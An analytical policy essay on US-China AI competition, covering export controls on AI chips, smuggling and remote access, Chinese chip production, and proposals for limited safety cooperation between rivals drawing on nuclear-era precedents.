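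*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) begins with governments that already believe they are in a race. Abiri says many of them have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", giving up safety rules in the hope of going faster. He leaves aside whether cooperation would be better, but he thinks the sacrifice does not make a country safer, partly because leads are short. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If he is right, racing makes AI less safe, but he does not set out to show that isolation started the race. His figure also gives some reason to doubt that isolation would hide a rival's AI, since capabilities that spread within months are not well hidden.

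Graylin and Triolo argued in *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025) that nobody can win such a contest. Triolo later described in the Cairo Review how it might turn secretive. If both governments decide that the race has come down to one or two companies, each may steer scarce computing power to its favourite. Those companies would then be obvious targets, and a government that feared losing might consider a cyber or physical attack on the other side's data centres. He writes that what matters is whether one government believes the other is ahead, and without talks it could easily be wrong.

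### What outsiders can see

Triolo's evidence about scientific contact is fairly weak. He writes that the United States has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences. He also says that no leading Chinese AI company attended a 2025 meeting in Singapore on AI safety research, although Chinese academics did. He does not show that the blacklists kept the companies away.

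*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) checked whether phrases in Chinese patents also appeared in Chinese or American scientific articles. In technologies that the United States treats as critical, the share of these phrases found in Chinese articles rose from 2% in 2000 to 24% in 2025, while the share found in American articles fell from 31% to 18%. Chinese inventors seem to draw less on American science than they used to, but most of this period came before the chip controls, and Chinese science improved enormously during it.

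Rented computing gives a clearer case of lost information. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, The Straits Times reported. The operator of a foreign data centre knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, even if it can't see what they are training. If Chinese companies respond to the November rule by moving that work home, no foreign operator will have those records. The rule is intended to prevent the work, and some of it may not happen.

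Companies that hold smuggled chips have a direct reason to hide them, because declaring them in a future count would expose how they were obtained. Even if the Chinese government wanted an honest count, its own companies might be reluctant to help.

Outsiders may also lose tools that they have not yet built, even if China hides nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says one possible side effect of export controls is that China makes its own chips, which foreigners then can't equip with on-chip mechanisms (hardware features that report or restrict how someone uses a chip). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the broader point that chip registries and supply-chain monitoring are practical only while very few factories make the best chips.

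Chinese companies have become more open in one important respect under the controls. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites the publicly downloadable weights of DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 as examples of a Chinese policy of spreading AI. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers turned to efficient models and better software when the best chips became hard to get. Triolo himself says that it is the leading American companies that are moving towards closed development, and that even allied governments will find it harder to judge how close these companies are to AGI.

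Foreigners can test a finished model once its weights are published, but the weights won't tell them how many chips a country has, what its next model can do or how its army uses the current one. Isolation might well reduce what outsiders know about China's hardware even as they learn more about its models. Knowledge of the hardware would matter more for an agreement that limited computing power.

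### What a rival loses by refusing

Triolo claims that American policy "has blocked—and will continue to preclude" progress on an international system for AI safety. That looks too strong given the events of 2026. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi agreed earlier in the year to improve communication on AI risks. In Shenzhen, three days after the new chip rule, Xi still called for coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

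Agreeing to talks is much easier than agreeing to limits, though, and neither president has accepted a cap on AI. The two governments were still preparing for an official dialogue on AI safety when the rule came out, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute over hardware might affect it. Triolo would negotiate over some of the controls in such talks. He suggests easing those on chips for running finished models, as a confidence-building measure, and admitting Chinese companies to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

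China's behaviour later in November somewhat supports the idea that a state with more to lose is more restrained. As part of a trade truce, China had suspended its export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was about to expire, and Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse, but extended it to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was preserving the truce and keeping the AI dispute separate from it, while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Xi also wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027, so the truce may not be the only reason for China's restraint.

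The episode fits the fifth step of the argument, but it also shows that China is far from the condition that step describes, since chip controls have left most of its trade with the United States in place. The warning applies more strongly to Russia and Iran, which have much less American trade left to lose, or to a policy that cut China off much more widely.

China has often retaliated by restricting trade. In December 2024 it banned exports of several minerals to the United States in response to wider American chip restrictions. In August 2026 it announced tighter controls on drones and their components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and countermeasures against six American entities. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presented the package as a response to American restrictions. The evidence for this kind of retaliation is much stronger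 than the evidence for concealment, and the retaliation reduces trade further, on top of the American restrictions.

### China's own choices

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues that the critics have cause and effect wrong. It says self-reliance is "longstanding doctrine" in the Communist Party, not a response to American policy. China was spending heavily on chips long before 2022, and The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* dates the effort from 2014.

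The critics can reply with ITIF's point about incentives. Before the controls, a Chinese company could ignore the party's doctrine and buy a better chip from Nvidia, and the controls took that choice away. In making this reply, the critics accept that China would have sought substitutes anyway and claim only that the controls sped up the search. China has ordered few H200s since Washington reopened sales, which is consistent with both views. FDD could say that Beijing never wanted to depend on American chips, and the critics could say that it makes little sense for Chinese companies to rely on a supplier that has already cut them off once.

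Supporters of the controls also argue that openness did not keep civilian technology out of China's armed forces. FDD says China wants advanced AI for military modernisation, and concludes that Washington should deny it the technology. Triolo answers that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with "little or no links" to the military, and that no government would let military-linked firms send sensitive data to a foreign cloud. The point about sensitive data is plausible, but a company can train a model abroad on public text and bring it home, and an army can download an open model without any link to the company that made it. Critics of the controls would do better to concede that China's army will use civilian AI whatever Washington does, and argue that this makes it more important to know how much AI China has.

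China's own restrictions are harder for them to explain away. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, two to three times the estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The rule would also cover models with at least two trillion parameters and models that rank in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. Foreigners could still use these models over the internet, but a company would need a licence to install one in a data centre abroad.

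The critics can answer that these controls came after four years of American ones and exempt technology already in the public domain, including open-source releases. This is a fair answer for model weights, but not for data. The October package would also ban companies from offering foreigners models trained on what China calls "core data", and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Both categories come from China's Data Security Law, which Beijing passed in 2021, more than a year before the first broad American chip controls.

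## The case for limited cooperation between rivals

The United States and China are restricting each other's access to AI technology while preparing to talk about AI safety. Advocates of limited cooperation consider these compatible because they think two states can compete to have the most capable AI and still work together where a failure would hurt both.

Supporters of limited cooperation disagree about when to involve China. Some want American and Chinese experts to start working together now on narrow technical problems. Others want the United States to build a coalition with its allies first and seek an agreement with China later.

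### What each kind of safety research gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic version of the first approach in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They point out that researchers already cooperate a good deal. Since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author at all. The American and Chinese governments have done much less. They held one dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

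Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival on AI. Joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, a drawback for a state that wants those gains for itself. It could help the rival more than the leading state. It could expose secrets outside AI, for example if a study of AI hacking required details of a country's own digital infrastructure. Finally, a rival could use the project for sabotage, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

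They then consider four areas of research.

| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Tools that confirm how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; one side builds in a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Check only agreed claims; develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
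| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know |
| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The rival uses it to build harmful systems, or tampers with it | Begin with general software for running tests |
| **Evaluations** | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | The rival learns how to get more out of its own models | Begin with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased content |

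They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. Verification is easier because it checks a claim someone has already made. If an inspector asks what data a developer trained a model on, the answer may reveal a valuable secret. If the developer has already named a dataset, the inspector only needs to confirm or refute that claim. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over and photograph each other's territory, similarly limited what visitors could learn by allowing only certified sensors of a set resolution.

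Joint development also helps because a government is more likely to trust a measuring tool that its own engineers helped design. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verifying limits on nuclear tests.

Protocols are a good area for cooperation because they mostly record existing knowledge. Cooperating on evaluations is harder because developers can also use a good test of a dangerous skill to measure their progress in improving it. Testers also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can be valuable in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

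This ranking covers only the risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later work, but a topic can be safe to discuss partly because little depends on it. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, would be useful but would not oblige either country to report one. Verification has more to offer because any limit on AI would need it. However, research on verification is much easier to accept than verification itself, and the most informative checks, such as sending inspectors into data centres, are also likely to expose the most sensitive information.

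### Locks on nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for helping a rival with safety is the permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed these locks around 1960, and John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in 1962. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, compares them with AI safety methods and looks at three countries that might have received the locks.

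In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so better Soviet locks made Americans safer too.

Washington did not share the lock technology with China or Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that the locks would do harm in Pakistan. A government worried about theft or a mutinous officer has reason to keep its weapons far from ready to fire. With good locks, it might keep them at higher readiness, which could increase the overall danger. Washington did help Pakistan in less sensitive ways. David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported in 2007 that it had spent almost $100 million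 on securing the country's arsenal, including on helicopters and night-vision goggles.

RAND also thinks that earlier contact between experts helped the exchange with the Soviet Union, and that the lack of it made cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. It concludes that American and Chinese AI experts should get to know one another now, even if they share nothing sensitive.

The Soviet case is weak evidence that trust between experts helps rivals share safety technology. McNaughton spoke less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were tense. Bucknall and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, attribute the sharing to its clear benefits to both sides and the simplicity of the early locks. American officials could describe the locks without revealing anything important about the weapons. Trust between experts probably matters more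 when a technology takes months to explain and the explanation reveals other information, as with much AI safety research.

Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear experts have had mixed results. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s, with nuclear science, power and security following soon after. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material, until a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. Cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. But experts from both countries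 met at the centre in July 2026 for unofficial talks. The earlier contacts did not protect official cooperation from the rivalry, but they left people on both sides who still had a place to meet.

### Does safety research help a rival go faster?

The main difficulty with comparing AI safety methods to warhead locks is that the safety methods often change the AI itself, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. RAND warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

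Some training methods serve both safety and political control. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that rate more highly. This can discourage harmful answers, but it can also teach a model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. It also makes models more useful, which is a large gain for a developer short of chips. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

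Other methods can improve AI capabilities less directly. Developers can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. According to RAND, interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases suggested more efficient designs. Those designs were no safer, but they made AI more accessible to developers with less hardware, including Chinese companies under export controls.

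The objection is right that safety knowledge can spread capability, but OpenAI published its results, and Chinese developers could read them without any cooperation between governments. The risk of a joint project depends on how much it would add to what is already public. By the ChinaTalk estimate discussed earlier, Chinese companies already gain more than half a year by learning from American models and methods. Sharing unpublished training methods could add to that gain, while a tool that confirms how many chips are in a building would add very little.

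RAND partly accepts a related argument, that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same things anyway, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a good reason to keep some methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold verification research, which hardly affects the lead.

The fear about Pakistan's readiness also applies to AI. If Chinese systems became more dependable, China might use them in more dangerous places, including its armed forces. Suppose an AI system fails once in every thousand uses and an army uses it a thousand times a year, so the army can expect one failure a year. If a shared safety method halves the failure rate and the army responds by using the system five thousand times a year, it can expect two and a half failures. The method reduces failures only if the army uses the system less than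 twice as often as before.

Nobody knows how much more China's army would use AI systems if they became more reliable. If the army intends to use AI widely whatever the failure rate, safer systems are better for everyone near them. The worry that cooperation would encourage military use also applies mainly to methods that make AI more dependable. Counting chips, for example, does not make a weapon more reliable, so it gives an army no new reason to use one.

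RAND would mostly avoid the problem by limiting talks to non-technical subjects. Officials could compare frameworks for managing risk, or agree on which model abilities should cause alarm. The United States might also learn from China's experience with incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. RAND admits that even these talks could make a rival more confident about deploying AI.

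RAND and Bucknall et al. largely agree on protocols but differ on verification. Verification is a technical subject, so it would fall outside the safest course RAND describes. But if the two governments avoid working on it together, they could later agree on a limit and have no trusted way to check compliance.

### Allies first, rivals last

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out the second approach in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), proposing four institutions modelled largely on the control of nuclear technology.

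The first is national regulation of very large training runs. The second is an international agency that would set common safety and security standards and check that members followed them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. The fourth is a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and Western AI companies to build frontier models together.

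Belfield expected the largest training runs to need clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, so sharing the bill is part of the attraction. His closest model is the F-35 fighter, which several allies help to pay for under American leadership. Washington would make the final decisions, while its allies would have a say and could leave. The partnership would grow in five stages:

1. The allies agree on a pilot project and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips.
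2. They build a cluster, train a frontier model under strict security and give members access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the process with each new generation of chips, spending more each time.
4. Other companies and national projects join, because chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership.
5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries and becomes the main place where they monitor American and allied AI.

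China would not join at any stage. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable", chiefly because of the risk of spying and theft. He also expects the international agency to begin without China, though he recognizes that including every frontier state would make it harder for any of them to undercut the others on safety.

A club founded without China might well make the fifth stage harder, because by then China would have spent years outside a coalition designed to stay ahead. Belfield accepts that Beijing would probably object and could feel threatened, but he gives two reasons to think an agreement would still be possible.

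Export controls already exclude China and have strong support from both American parties. The Secure Chips Agreement offers China more than these controls do, because China could regain access to chips by accepting checks.

Belfield also thinks Beijing would find an allied project less frightening than a purely American one. Washington would have to tell its partners when a large training run was starting and how much compute it would use, and could share some of that information with China. A surprise attack would be harder to arrange if several governments had to agree to it in secret. The members could hardly hide a second project of the same size, because the allied project would grow in large, visible steps.

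This is a good answer to the fear of a secret project, but it does much less to reassure a government that fears the project it already knows about. If China believes that the partnership will give the United States lasting military superiority, accurate reports on its progress could make that fear worse. Belfield's plan depends on China choosing to make a deal, but he writes that a state with no hope of winning the race can also submit or threaten escalating coercion, including cyberattacks and even military strikes.

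Even if China accepted every check, it might be offered only older chips, because by the fourth stage chipmakers may be selling their best ones only to the partnership, which China cannot join. Belfield could fix this by reserving some of the newest chips for outsiders that comply, but the partnership would lose part of its lead. The offer is also worth less if China can make its own chips, which he thought in 2024 was "years if not decades away". Two years later, China was ordering few of the American chips it was allowed to buy.

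Belfield wants chips to have built-in features that help with monitoring, and some proposed designs would let an outside party switch the chips off remotely. If the allies built these features without China, Beijing would have good reason to suspect hidden ones. Bucknall and colleagues hope to prevent this distrust by having rivals develop verification tools together from the start.

The nuclear institutions that Belfield takes as models included the main rival from the start rather than leaving it until last. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA in 1957, and in 1967 it and the United States submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, another of his comparisons, is closer to his plan, because seven Western-aligned governments announced it in 1987 without the Soviet Union. Russia joined in 1995, after the Soviet Union had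 collapsed. China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, but the members did not admit it when it applied in 2004. A rival may therefore follow some of a club's rules from outside, although promising to restrict missile exports is a much smaller step than letting foreigners monitor its data centres.

Belfield's plan could involve China earlier without admitting it to the partnership. The risk of theft is greatest in building frontier models. It is much smaller in a body that writes standards or develops ways to verify compliance, so China could take part in that work while the allies kept their models and best chips to themselves.

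## Whether export controls have held China back

Export controls could have both slowed Chinese AI and helped China build its own chip industry. The first effect would show up in Chinese models now and the second in Chinese chip factories some years later, so evidence for one does not refute the other. Anyone judging the controls also has to specify which ones, because the United States has rewritten them almost every year since 2022, left a major rule unenforced, and twice allowed sales it had previously blocked.

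### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and certain equipment for making them. It also restricted Americans' work for Chinese chip factories, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes. The rule did not restrict older kinds of chip. BIS acted without US allies, and Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) warned that the long-term effect would depend on whether Japan, Taiwan and other chipmaking economies adopted similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking machines in 2023.

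A chip needed a licence only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data connections on its best chips, kept most of their arithmetic speed, and legally sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). Chips scoring 4,800 or more required a licence. BIS also covered some slower chips that packed a lot of computing into a small area, to prevent companies from splitting a fast chip into several slow ones and wiring them together.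 To stop resale through third countries, it extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, and to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries abroad.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them. To generate an answer, a chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each fragment of text, so fast memory can make up for slow arithmetic. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

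The December 2024 package included new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The controls covered memory sold separately, which Chinese chip designers had been buying abroad. BIS also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers whose purchases need special permission, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* reports.

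The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled model weights and required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Close allies could import freely, while many other countries could expect approval up to a cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts the cap at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, enough for a sizeable national data centre but not for a large business renting chips to China.

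When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it opened a second gap that it may not have intended. The rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad to a different part of the regulations, so some suppliers were unsure whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Even then, data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

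### Reopened sales

The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, agreed to license it in July, and in August arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December Trump approved sales of the stronger H200, which scores almost seven times as high as the H20, for a 25% share.

The January 2026 rule put conditions on H200 sales, including independent testing in the United States. A Chinese company could get a case-by-case review if it applied to install H200s in China, but BIS kept a presumption of denial for the same company's offices elsewhere, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. This favoured installation in China, where American inspectors have the least access.

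The US administration licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military.

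The approved chips were not necessarily delivered. Bessent's report that China was ordering few H200s is consistent with the approvals if Chinese companies applied for far more chips than they bought, or if Beijing stopped them from buying. Without delivery figures, nobody outside the companies and the two governments can tell how much the reopening helped Chinese AI.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

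The latest rule deals with remote access. BIS writes that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'".

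BIS adds up the scores of all the chips involved, including chips at other sites that work with them as a single pool. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s exceed the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need about four years to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to experiment or run a modest service, and could do so at several unconnected sites, but it could not train a frontier model that way in a useful time.

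Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), they have to find out how the data centre screens its own customers, and if the data centre refuses to tell them, BIS presumes that the suppliers know about the forbidden use.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the final customer is. The main exception is for companies with American headquarters, which can receive chips in these countries without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments every month. The commerce secretary can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

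The exemption for online retailers and social media companies covers only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, and anyone relying on it has to file a report with BIS. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips used there are not exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips in those data centres.

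Foreign data centres that already served these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from its 2023 rules, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. It now says that this always covered a data centre whose computing went mostly to a Chinese customer, and it advises companies that read the words differently to report themselves. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice about selling computing capacity would have a reasonable defence, and someone may challenge the new rule in court on the same grounds.

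Washington has since targeted particular companies, as the Megaspeed case below shows. Beijing did not specify the countermeasures it threatened, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and appears not to have taken any against this rule by early December.

### Chinese chips

China makes usable AI chips, but not nearly enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure, since it made his agency's controls look effective, but even Huawei's 2026 target is smaller than the number of American chips BIS approved for China in six months.

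The 910C does about three-quarters as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Nvidia's B300 scores more than four times as high as the 910C on the regulators' scale. Huawei makes up some of the difference by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the system outperformed Nvidia's best rack of the time while drawing almost four times the power. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power is a smaller handicap than it would be in the United States. Needing more chips is a more serious problem because China is short of them.

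In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and about 2% in 2027. His figures for 2027 depend on Huawei's published plans. The percentage falls because Nvidia was improving its chips and increasing production faster than Huawei was.

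The controls on machines and memory explain much of Huawei's difficulty. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon with short-wavelength light. ASML has never been able to ship one of these machines to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence since 2019. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC gets similar patterns from older machines by printing in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The other constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) called the bottleneck, since Huawei was using up memory it had stockpiled before the December 2024 rule.

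Production figures from 2024 and 2025 overstate what China could make alone, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made processors for some of Huawei's AI chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors, on orders from companies that hid Huawei's involvement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the November 2026 rule adds further checks on who designed a chip.

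### Smuggled and rented chips

Enough chips are smuggled into China to matter to a developer, but the number is hard to measure. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low figure would be a minor problem for the controls, but the high one would exceed Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output for 2025.

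China probably gets more computing power by renting chips than by smuggling them. In the Institute for Progress forecast quoted earlier, renting supplied more than four times as much. Renting also gives Chinese companies access to chips they can't buy. The H200 is the best chip Washington will license for China, but a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy the newer B300s and rent them out.

The Megaspeed case involves both routes. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had smuggled some of them into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

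Megaspeed also allegedly rented computing outside China to Chinese customers. Hardwareluxx's *Jensen Huang vor dem US-Kongress* reports that in November BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, together with its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and an Alibaba subsidiary that had a financing agreement with Speedmatrix. Moving the chips into China would have been illegal, but if they stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba's engineers logged in from Hangzhou, that may have been legal until November, regardless of what BIS now says about 2023.

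Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long dismissed reports that chips were reaching China, but on 1 December he gave two congressional committees a different account, in private and under oath. *US lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO Huang of 'willful blindness' on China risks*, by Eastland, Birnbaum and colleagues, reports that Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat at the session, said Huang acknowledged that Nvidia chips had gone to China. But in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Meeks says Huang spoke of American AI chips and did not specifically say Nvidia's. The committees plan to release a transcript. A Republican senator has also demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

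### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

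The estimates measure different things, and neither directly measures the gap between China and the United States. The open-weight estimate doesn't separate the two countries, because American companies release some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. The British figure covers two models and one kind of skill, and a developer can be well behind on hacking but almost level on mathematics, or the reverse. Both estimates also leave out models that companies in either country have built but not released.

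Epoch has also compared the two countries. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This bears more directly on whether export controls have held China back, but it compares only the best model in each country and doesn't measure how many copies each country can run. With the same model and ten times the chips, a country could serve ten times as many users or run ten times as many AI systems on research.

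A seven-month lag is surprisingly small if China has as few chips as the production figures suggest. Epoch has estimated that the compute behind frontier models grows four to five times a year. At that pace, a developer seven months behind uses a third to a half as much compute as the leader. A developer with a tenth as much would be about a year and a half behind, if compute were all that mattered. Chinese companies must therefore be making up the difference through better methods, learning from American models, or chips missing from the production figures. The ChinaTalk estimate discussed earlier suggests that learning from American models explains much of how they do so.

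Chinese developers say the shortage of advanced chips hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Both men had little to gain by telling Washington that its policy worked, although developers who are behind have some reason to blame their equipment. The Financial Times also reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. Together, this is fairly strong evidence that the controls slowed particular developers, but it does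 not show by how much.

### Self-reliance before and after 2022

Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. China also set up national chip funds of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second fund was 47% larger than the first and the third was 69% larger than the second, so spending was already rising and then rose somewhat faster.

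China's second national chip fund is imperfect evidence of what the country would have done without American restrictions. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, a few months before the fund was set up, so Beijing already had restrictions in mind. The years from 2014 to 2017 offer better evidence, because China had the money and the targets then but made slow progress. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 17% of the chips the country used in 2021, up from 13% in 2011.

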